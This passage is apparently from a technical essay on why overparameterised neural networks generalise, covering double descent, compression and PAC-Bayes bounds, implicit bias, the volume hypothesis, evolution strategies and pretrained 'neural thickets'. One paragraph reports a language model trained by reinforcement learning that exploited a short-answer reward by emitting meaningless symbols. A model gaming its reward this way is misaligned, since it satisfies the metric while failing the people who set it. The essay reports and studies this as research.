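Near 100 inputs, there is barely any choice of weights, and matching the noise takes very large ones. DS100's ninth-degree polynomial had the same problem. With 1,100 inputs, many small weights can match the noise together, and they have little effect on predictions for new examples.

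The table doesn't show how much of the signal is lost. In this setting, the smallest weights that fit the data miss a share 1 − n/d of the signal on average, which is 91% with 1,100 inputs. Adding parameters therefore reduces the error from noise but can make the predictions useless. Wilson shows double descent in a linear model that avoids this problem, because a preference for small weights suits its data. Each input is a copy of the true output with its own noise added. When there are many more inputs than examples, each input gets a weight of about 1/d, so the model roughly averages the copies. With 10,000 inputs, the noise in that average has a standard deviation of only about 0.01.

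Double descent is also older than its name. Wilson traces it to a 1989 paper by Manfred Opper and colleagues, and to later papers from 1990, 1991 and 1993. Belkin and colleagues found it in random forests, which average many decision trees, as well as in neural networks.

### Wilson's reply

Wilson concludes that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". He agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain the results above. But he thinks people mistook these two measures for the whole of statistical theory, and that other parts, some from the 1980s and 1990s, handle large networks well.

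His main idea is the soft inductive bias. The classical way to avoid overfitting is to rule functions out, for example by allowing only cubics. A soft bias rules nothing out but prefers some functions to others that fit equally well. Wilson's example is a polynomial of very high degree whose higher coefficients cost more:

$$
\text{loss}(w)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\sum_j\gamma^{\,j}w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1
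$$

Here w_j is the coefficient of xʲ. If σ is small, the first term dominates, so the polynomial has to fit the data almost perfectly, and the second term determines the choice among near-perfect fits.

A single data point shows how much this matters. Suppose y = 1 at x = 1, and the model is a polynomial of degree 150. Any such polynomial fits the point if its 151 coefficients add up to 1. Minimising the sum of the squared coefficients sets each one to 1/151, and the polynomial's value at x = 1.1 is then about 118,000. If the penalty on each squared coefficient instead doubles with each power of x, the coefficients are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the value at x = 1.1 is 1.11. Both polynomials come from the same model class and fit the data perfectly.

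Wilson fitted a polynomial of degree 150, with the penalty doubling in this way, to points from two wavy curves and to pure noise. The polynomial described the curves reasonably well and fitted the noise perfectly, just as Zhang's networks could learn real labels and memorise random ones. This combination is called benign overfitting.

In another test he compared an ordinary quadratic, an ordinary polynomial of degree 15, and a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty on each coefficient that grew with the power of its term. He fitted them to between 10 and 100 points from a quadratic, a polynomial of degree 15 or a cosine. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others in every case. This result qualifies Abu-Mostafa's rule that a model's complexity should match the amount of data, since one large model with a suitable penalty worked for all the amounts tested.

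Wilson's other main example is the Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that predicts an output by combining the training outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are similar to the new one. Some common versions are equivalent to regression with infinitely many parameters. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov had used one to repeat the experiment with partly randomised CIFAR-10 labels. It fitted all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still did reasonably well on new pictures, though its performance fell steadily as more labels were wrong.

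The polynomial and Gaussian process examples show that a model can fit noise and still predict well without any special property of neural networks. But Wilson chose the polynomial's penalty himself, and nobody explicitly specifies which functions a network should favour. He thinks large networks favour simple functions anyway, partly because such functions take up more of the space of possible weights. He also cites evidence that larger networks compress to smaller files after training, and calls the reason for this an open question.

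### A bound based on file size

Wilson's formal argument uses the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing any data, we give every function h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

$$
\text{true error}(h)\;\le\;\text{training error}(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}
$$

To prove the bound, we start with one function fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its training error is below its true error by t or more to e^(−2nt²). For each function h, we set this limit equal to P(h)δ and solve for the margin t, which gives the square root above. The chance that at least one function exceeds its margin is then at most the sum of P(h)δ over all functions, which is at most δ. The bound therefore also covers the function that training picks, even though that choice depends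 on the data.

One way to choose the weights is by file size. There are 2⁸¹⁹² possible files of 8,192 bits, or one kilobyte, so each can have a weight of 2⁻⁸¹⁹². Suppose we train a network on 50,000 examples and manage to compress it to such a file. With 95% confidence, the margin is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{8{,}192\ln 2+\ln 20}{2\times 50{,}000}}\;\approx\;0.24
$$

If the compressed network gets 5% of the training examples wrong, its true error is at most about 29%. Without compression, a network with 25 million weights of 32 bits each takes up 800 million bits. The same formula then gives a margin of about 74, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. The number of parameters affects the margin only by changing the size of the file.

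The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, and the file for a network that reproduces them can't be much smaller except by luck. The margin for a file of that size is 1.07. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for a network that has memorised random labels, as it should be.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a distribution Q over good networks. In the form given by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*,

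$$
\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\text{true error}]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\text{training error}]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac n\delta+2}{2n-1}}
$$

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from the weighting P that we chose in advance. It is smaller when many networks would do equally well, because we then don't need to specify which one. If any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally weighted files would work, this saves 1,000 bits.

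The mathematics is sound, but small margins require extreme compression. To get a margin of 0.05 from 50,000 examples, we would have to compress the network to about 45 bytes. Like the guarantee for test error, the bound holds only for examples drawn independently from the same source.

### Bounds for real networks

The first bounds of this kind for large image networks were barely informative. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed ordinary trained networks to obtain a bound for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They guaranteed an error of at most 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing.

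Lotfi and colleagues did better by making networks compressible during training. They restrict the weights to the form θ = θ₀ + Aw, where θ₀ is the random starting weights, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a much shorter list of numbers. The file then needs to store only w, whose entries they round to a few learned values. Their best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, took up 0.38 kilobytes.

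| Images | Random guessing | Bound with weights P fixed before seeing the data | Bound with P based on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The 16.6% for CIFAR-10, which Wilson cites as a sign that these bounds can be surprisingly tight, comes from the last column, and Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that this column doesn't explain generalisation. They first train a network on part of the data, then count only the bits needed to describe later changes to it. Almost no changes are needed, so the bound amounts to the first network's error on the remaining examples plus a safety margin. It confirms that the network works on new pictures, much as a test set would. The bound that covers all of the training is 58.2%.

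Some of Lotfi and colleagues' comparisons are more informative than the exact values of their bounds. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, each with 500,000 parameters. One was convolutional, meaning that it applies the same small filters across the picture, and the other was a plain network without this structure. The convolutional network was more compressible and had the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that filters pick up, the plain network had the advantage. When they shuffled the labels, both bounds were vacuous. This supports Wilson, because compressibility changed along with generalisation in all three cases.

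However, their bounds favour models with fewer parameters, although larger networks usually generalise better. They suggest that better compression methods might reverse this.

Language models need a different version of the bound because the tokens in a text aren't independent. Whole documents could serve as the examples, but a model may have hundreds of times more parameters than there are documents in its training data, and the compression then has to be so severe that it ruins the model. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, count tokens instead. They consider models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. At 3 bits per parameter, such a model takes up only about 0.1 nats per token of training text (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

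For a typical model, they get a margin of about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2, which guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11. A loss of 2 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 13.5%, a loss of 3.8 to about 2.2%, and random guessing to 0.002%. The guarantee is far from the model's actual performance, but much further from random guessing.

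Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the largest because it didn't compress properly. The bound improved as the models grew, which supports Wilson's view over the idea that more parameters mean weaker guarantees. But the bound covers only predictions of the next token after passages like those in the training text, not whole new documents. Finzi and colleagues also admit that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

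### Compressible, but why?

This last admission points to the main weakness in Wilson's reply. The bound applies once someone has a network that fits the data and compresses well, but it doesn't explain why training should produce one. In Lotfi's case, training did so partly because the researchers forced it to, by training only a short list of numbers. Wilson replies that networks trained this way often do nearly as well as ordinary ones, and that newer bounds such as Finzi's don't need the restriction. These points are fair, but they show only that compressible solutions exist and that training can find them.

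Sterkenburg and colleagues think the word "simple" obscures a gap in explanations like Wilson's. In capacity theory, simplicity is a property of a model class, and a theorem connects it to generalisation. In newer explanations, a single function counts as simple if its weights are small or its description is short. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem connects these properties to generalisation, and calling them "simplicity" makes an undefended assumption look like an established principle.

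The countable-hypothesis bound partly answers this objection, since it is a theorem about functions with short descriptions. But its proof relies only on the fact that few functions can have short descriptions, so it would hold equally well if we assigned those descriptions at random. Compression works for photographs because, under ordinary ways of storing networks, some function with a short description happens to classify photographs well, and the theorem doesn't explain why. So I think Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the explanation is incomplete, even though Wilson is right that a guarantee exists.

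Zhang and Louis (2025), who argue in *Position* that many measures of generalisation are fragile, also tested the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues by computing the two parts of the bound separately for training sets of different sizes. The compressed network's training error was large and grew with the number of examples, n, although ordinary networks fit their training data almost perfectly. The complexity term KL(Q‖P) stayed nearly flat on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The margin still shrinks with more data because the formula divides by n, but this division would have the same effect on any task. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound mostly reflects how much accuracy the network loses when compressed. This result counts against using tight compression bounds as explanations, but not against their validity.

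They are more positive about a PAC-Bayes bound that Valle-Pérez and Louis had developed from work of the 1990s. The bound depends on how likely a network with random weights is to reproduce the training labels. If random weights produce the right labels relatively often, the network's structure favours suitable functions before training begins. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested the bound on 19 network designs and five collections of images. It correctly predicted which collections were harder, how quickly error fell with more data, and many of the differences between designs.

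This is better evidence for Wilson's view than the compression bounds, because it attributes the preference to the network itself and makes predictions that could have failed. But the bound can't capture the effects of network width or training method. To compute it, researchers also replace the network with a Gaussian process, which doesn't learn new features from the data.

Any PAC-Bayes bound depends heavily on the choice of P. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares a classical bound, based on distributions over weights, with a new one based on distributions over data. For a linear model with 7,850 parameters, the classical bound is 45.2%. For a network with 4.2 million parameters and a test error of 0.82%, the classical bound is 946.8% and the new bound is 8.78%. So the PAC-Bayes framework can handle large networks, as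 Wilson says, but some PAC-Bayes bounds fail as badly as capacity theory did.

### Bounds based on learned features

Göring and colleagues examine the last layer before the network's final decision, rather than measuring the complexity of the weights. In this layer, each picture has become a list of at least several hundred numbers. If the network has learned useful features, pictures of frogs should have similar lists. To check this, they classify each new picture by a vote among the training pictures with the most similar lists, a method called nearest neighbours.

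One way to bound a network's error is to split the training data into five parts, train a network on four of them and use the fifth for checking. If the network trained on all the data gets a picture wrong, at least one of three things must have happened: the nearest neighbours gave the wrong label, the network trained on four parts disagreed with them, or the two networks disagreed with each other. The true error is therefore at most the sum of the rates at which these happen. For ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, the measured rates on CIFAR-10 were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. With allowances for chance, the upper bound on the error is 12.4%. The error on the test set was 4.3%.

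This bound doesn't explain learning by Lotfi and colleagues' standard either, since it relies on checking networks against examples they weren't trained on. Its three parts are more useful. Göring and colleagues trained ResNet-18 at widths up to 32 times the smallest and found that the nearest-neighbour error fell steadily as the network grew. Only the disagreement between the network and the nearest neighbours rose and then fell, peaking near the width at which the network could just fit the training data. In these networks, then, double descent came from the final layer, which made poor use of features that were already good. This fits Wilson's view that double descent is an ordinary regression effect, because the final layer is a regression on the features below it.

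Learned features are harder to fit into Wilson's account. Göring and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-18 with the same number of parameters, one trained on ImageNet and one with random weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier got 18.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong using the trained network's features, and 63.3% wrong using the random network's. A polynomial always uses the same powers of x, and an ordinary Gaussian process uses a fixed measure of similarity, so neither can improve in this way. Wilson accepts the difference and lists feature learning among the things that set neural networks apart. His example is predicting the angle of a face. Two photographs of faces at the same angle can differ in almost every pixel, but a trained network can represent them as similar.

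Göring and colleagues also tested whether good features cause generalisation or just accompany it. They trained networks to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, and added a penalty for giving pictures of the same digit similar features. The networks still fitted nearly all the training examples, but their accuracy on new pictures fell towards the 10% expected from random guessing. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it isn't quite conclusive, because the penalty applied to every hidden layer and may have damaged other things the networks needed.

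If generalisation depends on features, a theory has to explain why training on real data produces good features when the same network could have memorised every example without them. Göring and colleagues leave open how gradient descent produces good features.

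## Does it matter how the parameters are found?

Gradient descent may find good features because it is more likely to reach some perfect fits than others. Or perhaps nearly every perfect fit is good, in which case hill climbing, evolution or even pure guessing should produce networks that generalise equally well.

### One example and two weights

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the output 2. Any weights that satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it perfectly. The squared loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and its slope is the same for both weights:

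$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2}=2\,(w_1+w_2-2)
$$

Gradient descent therefore always changes the two weights by the same amount. From (0, 0), with a step size of 0.1, it moves to (0.4, 0.4), then to (0.64, 0.64), and approaches (1, 1). A hill climber that changes only w₁ ends at (2, 0), where the loss is also zero. For the new input (1, 0), the gradient descent model predicts 1 and the hill climber's model predicts 2. The gradient descent model is better if the true output is the sum of the inputs, and the hill climber's is better if the true output is twice the first input.

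Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias, because it appears in neither the loss nor the model class. In linear regression, every step of gradient descent adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, the solution that made double descent possible in the previous section. The result also depends on the starting point, and from (3, 0) gradient descent would end at (2.5, −0.5).

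The way the parameters enter the model can also change the result. Suppose the training input is (2, 1) and the output is still 2. Gradient descent from zero now ends at (0.8, 0.4). But suppose we write w₁ as u₁² and w₂ as u₂², start both u's at 0.001 and take small steps. Each u grows in proportion to its own size, and u₁ grows at twice the percentage rate of u₂ because its input is twice as large. By the time w₁ has grown a millionfold, from 0.000001 to about 1, w₂ has grown only a thousandfold, to 0.001. The second input then has almost no effect on the model's output, although the loss and the search method are the same.

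A deep network multiplies weights together across many layers, so it's hard to work out which solutions gradient descent tends to find. Several groups have instead tried finding the parameters without gradient descent.

### The volume hypothesis

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested a method they called Guess and Check, which picks all of a network's weights at random and repeats until the network gets every training example right. They reported that networks found this way did about as well on new pictures as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses small random batches of examples. Their volume hypothesis is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of the space than those that don't. On this view, gradient descent is mainly a fast way to find a typical fit.

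This isn't true of the two-weight model. If we draw both weights uniformly between −2 and 2 and keep only the pairs that fit the first example, every point on the line between (0, 2) and (2, 0) is equally likely. The prediction for (1, 0) could then be anything from 0 to 2. The hypothesis is that, by contrast, most perfect fits of a real network make similar, good predictions.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the way Chiang's group drew the starting weights made SGD less accurate. They used 16 handwritten 0s and 7s from MNIST to produce 2,000 networks with each method. When they drew the starting weights as Chiang's group had, uniformly between −1 and 1, SGD got 83.6% of new digits right and guessing got 82.8%. With more common starting weights, SGD got 96.3%.

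Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for such a network, so its output scores are large too. If the right category's score is ahead by s, the log loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)). For a lead of 20 this is about two billionths, and the slope is just as small. SGD therefore almost stopped as soon as the network got its training examples right, even if they were close to the boundary between the categories. Guessing doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which category has the higher score.

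Peleg and Hein also took networks found by guessing and trained them further with SGD. These networks already fitted all their training examples, but nearly all of them got better at classifying new digits. The fits that work better on new digits must therefore have been rarer than the ones guessing usually found, and SGD moved the networks toward them.

Widening the networks improved the results of SGD but had little effect on those of guessing. Adding layers made the results of guessing worse, and either worsened those of SGD or didn't improve them. So in these experiments the benefit of width came from the search method, while the harm from depth seems to have come from the architecture.

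This is strong evidence against Chiang's original comparison, but it covers only very small training sets. A random rule for two categories fits n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in four billion for 32 examples, so Peleg and Hein could not test training sets much larger than that.

### Wide and deep products of matrices

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that the answer can depend on a network's shape. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model that theorists often use in place of a real network. The task is to recover a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. In their experiments, the table had 25 entries and there were 15 measurements. The true table had rank one, meaning that every row was a multiple of the same row.

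The model is a product of several matrices, like a neural network without the non-linear steps. Its depth is the number of matrices, and its width is the size of the middle matrices. As the width grows, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights at random and ignoring the data.

The two-weight model shows why. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero. Their sum then gives no information about their difference. If we keep only the draws with w₁ + w₂ = 2, the difference is as random as before, so the prediction for (1, 0), which is half the sum plus half the difference, is still random. In a very wide product, each entry of the table is a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so the measurements give no information about what they didn't measure.

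An older theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the table when there are two matrices and the measurements are suitable. Together, the two results prove that gradient descent generalises in a case where guessing does not.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others, so it's nearly rank one before any data is used. Almost every guess that fits the measurements then recovers the true table, and the chance that it doesn't falls at least as fast as one over the depth.

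The deep product happens to favour exactly the structure that the true table has. There's no reason to expect such a match between a small image network and handwritten digits, so this result need not contradict Peleg and Hein, whose guesses got worse with depth. The proof about depth also requires that the model has no non-linear steps and that its weights are rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. The proof about width allows some non-linear steps, such as tanh, but not the common one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Both results contain unspecified constants, so we can't use them to work out how wide or deep a network has to be.

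### Larger training sets

Yang and colleagues found support for the volume hypothesis with a method borrowed from molecular simulation. In many of their models, the most common kind of fit generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko noticed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that Yang's group had used many more training examples than Peleg and Hein, so they tested training sets of sizes in between.

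To make this possible, they used networks in which every weight is either 1 or −1. Their base network has about 76,000 weights, which gives about 2 to the power of 76,000 possible networks. They explored these with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that flips a few weights at a time, records how often it has visited each combination of training and test accuracy, and favours the combinations it has visited less. The more strongly it has to avoid a combination to spread its visits evenly, the more networks have that combination. The slowest run took 645 hours.

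The table gives the share of new pictures that the base network got right. "Random fit" is the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training example. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing. Both collections have ten categories.

| Pictures | Training examples | Random fit | Gradient descent on all examples | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
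| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the gap between random fits and gradient descent shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the search method matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture becomes the main factor as data accumulate. The gap doesn't always shrink steadily, however. For a deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

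The gap also shrinks partly because every method has fewer errors left to avoid as accuracy rises. With 30 MNIST examples, the random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. By this measure, the random fit was catching up with gradient descent on Fashion-MNIST but falling further behind on MNIST.

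Gradient descent on all the examples did at least as well as SGD in nearly every row, so its advantage over guessing can't come from the randomness of small batches. All these networks are small, though, and few networks used in practice restrict their weights to two values. Even 600 examples is only 1% of MNIST's usual training set.

### Simple functions in random networks

Chiang's group was partly right. A network with parameters picked at random from those that fit 600 digits classifies 75% of new digits correctly, whereas guessing would get 10% right. Gradient descent can't explain this, so something about the network itself must favour useful functions.

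The previous sections described evidence that networks with random weights usually compute simple functions of binary inputs. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied which parts of a network are responsible. They gave networks random weights, fed them the two coordinates of each point on a grid, and drew each network's outputs as a greyscale picture. They measured how complicated each picture was, for example by how much fine detail it had and how well it compressed.

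Networks that replace negative numbers with zero nearly always produced smooth, simple pictures, however deep they were and however large their weights. With tanh or a sine wave in place of that step, the pictures became much more complicated as depth or weight size increased. The width of a network made no difference to how complicated its pictures were. Two other common components also pushed networks toward simple functions: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer.

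So not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Teney and colleagues built one with no bias towards either slow or rapid variation. With random parameters, it produced pictures that looked like noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was practically useless on new data. On tasks with complicated targets, such as arithmetic on a clock, networks biased towards more complicated functions can do better than the usual kind. Developers have tended to keep the components that worked, and apparently these suit the fairly simple functions that people usually want to learn.

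This also shows that the volume hypothesis is incomplete as an explanation, because whether a function generalises depends on the task. Pakman and colleagues therefore think that the preference for simple functions is the real explanation, and that good solutions occupy large volumes because of this preference when the target is simple.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the volume around individual networks. For a trained language model with 31 million parameters, they put the chance that a network with random starting weights would behave almost identically to it at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. This is compatible with the volume hypothesis, which compares good fits with bad fits rather than with all possible networks. To make that comparison, they trained an image network to fit its training pictures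 while doing badly on certain others. It occupied less volume than a normally trained network, as the hypothesis predicts. But they say it's unclear how accurate their estimates are, and they reject the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training picks networks exactly in proportion to volume and loss.

### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

No one could train a large language model by guessing all its weights. But after pretraining, other search methods work surprisingly well for the later stages of training.

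An evolution strategy estimates a slope by scoring randomly perturbed copies of the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, choosing each token partly at random, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. Qiu and colleagues compared the two methods on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, solved 10.0% of the puzzles before training and 60.5% after training with an evolution strategy. The best result from their first set of reinforcement learning programs was 32.5%. Stronger programs in the February 2026 version of the paper raised this to 43.8%, so the size of the lead depends a good deal on which reinforcement learning program is used for comparison.

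The evolution strategy beat reinforcement learning on all seven models tested, by 0.9 to 16.7 percentage points. Its settings were the same throughout, while reinforcement learning was tuned separately for each model. On harder mathematics problems, the two methods were about level. On the MATH500 test, for example, three models trained with evolution strategies scored 76.6% to 80.6%, compared with 78.0% to 80.6% for three published models trained with reinforcement learning. The original model scored 53.0%.

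The two methods sometimes reached similar scores but produced models that behaved differently. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model with seven billion parameters for giving short answers. When trained with reinforcement learning, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model. When trained with the evolution strategy, it never did this, even without a penalty. When the two methods earned almost the same reward, about 0.91 and 0.92, reinforcement learning had changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as the evolution strategy had, by a standard measure.

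This is a version of the two-weight example in a real language model. The reward favoured short answers without requiring them to make sense, and the search methods found different solutions. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an evolution strategy is less likely to exploit flaws in the reward because it maximises the average score of many perturbed copies of the model. A trick that works only for one exact set of parameter values would not raise this average much. They haven't tested that explanation directly, and the experiment involved a single model and four runs per setting.

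### Random guesses around a pretrained model

An evolution strategy still takes many steps, each of which depends on the last. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tried a method with no such steps. They made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, added different random noise to each copy's weights, scored every copy on a small set of problems, and kept the best 50. They then answered new questions by taking a vote among the 50 copies' answers.

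This method matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies in most of Gan and Isola's tests, with the same amount of training computation. The models had up to eight billion parameters, and the tasks included mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Gan and Isola compare a large pretrained model to a thicket because many nearby settings of the weights are better at some particular task. In larger models, a larger share of random changes helped. The changes mostly produced specialists, so a copy that was better at arithmetic might be worse at chemistry.

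The effect also appeared in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After the network was pretrained on a mixture of waves, lines and steps, small random changes to its weights made it continue a new curve in many different ways, some of them right. Without pretraining, the same changes had almost no effect on its predictions. When it was pretrained only on straight lines, it already predicted lines almost perfectly, so the changes could barely improve its predictions. This suggests that varied pretraining puts many useful functions close together in the space of weights.

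The comparison with other methods isn't quite even, because a vote of 50 copies takes 50 times as much computation to run as a single model. Voting also improves the other methods. On Countdown, it raised evolution strategies and both kinds of reinforcement learning tested to about 79%. Some of the improvement is superficial. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0 percentage points came from putting answers that were already right into the required format, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model had got wrong.

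In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of voting from that of guessing. On Countdown, the original three-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 15.5% of the puzzles, and the best of 1,000 randomly altered copies solved 18.9%. A vote of the best 20 copies solved 50.1%. On this task, random guessing found models that did well by voting together, but none that did much better than the original alone.

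They then replaced random guessing with a search that uses earlier scores to predict which change to try next. With 200 trials, it matched or beat 1,000 random trials in most single-model tests. But on MATH500, the copies it found with the highest scores on the problems used for selection did worse than the original model on new problems. When there was no better model nearby, a more effective search overfitted more. These results are preliminary and vary a lot between runs. One search found a copy that solved 34.5% of the Countdown puzzles by itself, but Cendra's group could not find anything similar again.

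In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer one explanation of why such crude methods work in a space with billions of dimensions. They found that when developers adapt a language model to a task, most of the change inside the model is the same for every input. They then trained only this part, a fixed list of numbers added at each layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard adaptation method with roughly a hundred times as many parameters, reached 74.5%.

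If a constant push is enough, the pretrained model already contains most of what the task requires, and many search methods can find the push. This explanation works less well when the task is new to the model. When the model could learn an arbitrary rule only from the new examples, as with a made-up letter cipher, the shared part of the change preserved 74% of the improvement, compared with 92% for simple operations such as copying the input.

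### Evolution without gradient descent

All these experiments on language models started from models already pretrained with gradient descent. When Gan and Isola applied their method to models with no pretraining, the results stayed near zero at every size. Their results therefore give little evidence about whether evolution could replace gradient descent for all of training.

Attempts to evolve networks from scratch have mostly used much smaller networks. Qiu and colleagues cite an evolution strategy that trained an image network with about three million parameters and approached the results of SGD when the population was large enough, and a genetic algorithm without recombination that worked on networks with up to about four million parameters. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a small recurrent language model, which reads text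 one piece at a time and does all its calculations in whole numbers. Their method needs less computation for each perturbation, which allows populations in the hundreds of thousands.

Evolution can train a language model from scratch, but this is far from showing that it can train a good one with a reasonable amount of compute. For pretraining, where nearly all the parameters still have to change, no other method has come close to backpropagation in practice.

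### The same picture from two different networks

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared what is inside networks, rather than what they do as in the experiments so far, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They started with networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures. Each picture comes from a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set, and the program mutated or combined the underlying networks to make the next set. After many rounds, some visitors had produced recognisable images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

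Kumar's group rewrote the evolved skull network as an ordinary layered network. They then trained a network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look practically identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the evolved network, changing certain single weights opens and closes the skull's mouth or makes one eye wink without disturbing the rest of the picture. Changing a weight in the trained network usually distorts several parts of the skull at once.

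They call the trained network's internals "fractured" and "entangled". Fractured means that the network computes separately, in different places, what it should compute once, such as the symmetry between the left and right halves of the face. Entangled means that features that should be independent affect one another. They suspect that large networks have the same problem, and that it makes these networks worse at generalising and at learning new things.

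The experiment can't show that this is true of large models, though it would be a serious drawback of gradient descent if it were. The networks are tiny, and each draws only one picture. They learned from every point of the picture, so there were no new inputs to test how well each network generalises. The evidence that the evolved network is better organised comes from what happens when its weights are changed, and training never rewarded either network for how it responds to such changes.

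The comparison also changes much more than the search method. The evolved networks started small and grew, while the trained one had its final size from the beginning. Picbreeder's visitors kept whatever looked interesting rather than aiming for a skull, and each step built on a picture that someone had already liked. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran evolution with pictures from the site as fixed targets, and it usually failed to reproduce them. The tidy internals may therefore come from passing through simpler pictures rather than from using mutations. To test this, one could train a network by gradient descent on the skull's ancestors, one after another, and then change its weights to see whether the mouth opens.

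## What is inside a fitted network?

Picbreeder's skull network and the copy trained by gradient descent draw practically the same picture in different ways, so knowing which function a network computes doesn't tell us how it computes it. The question of how hardly arises in ordinary curve fitting. When DS100's students fit a cubic, the powers of x are given, and fitting only sets their coefficients. Training a neural network sometimes only sets coefficients too, on features that its random starting weights already provide, and sometimes builds new features and even procedures. A change of scale can be enough to switch the same network from one to the other.

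### When training only sets coefficients

Take a model with one parameter, f(x) = tanh(θx), and start from θ = 1. If θ moves only slightly, we can replace the function by its tangent:

$$
\tanh(\theta x)\;\approx\;\tanh(x)+(\theta-1)\,x\,\big(1-\tanh^2 x\big)
$$

The right-hand side is a regression with one fixed feature, x(1 − tanh²x), and one coefficient, θ − 1. The approximation is good only while θ stays near its starting value of 1. At x = 1, it gives 0.804 for θ = 1.1, where the true value is 0.800, but 1.60 for θ = 3, where the true value is 0.995.

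With many parameters, the same approximation is

$$
f(x,\theta)\;\approx\;f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)
$$

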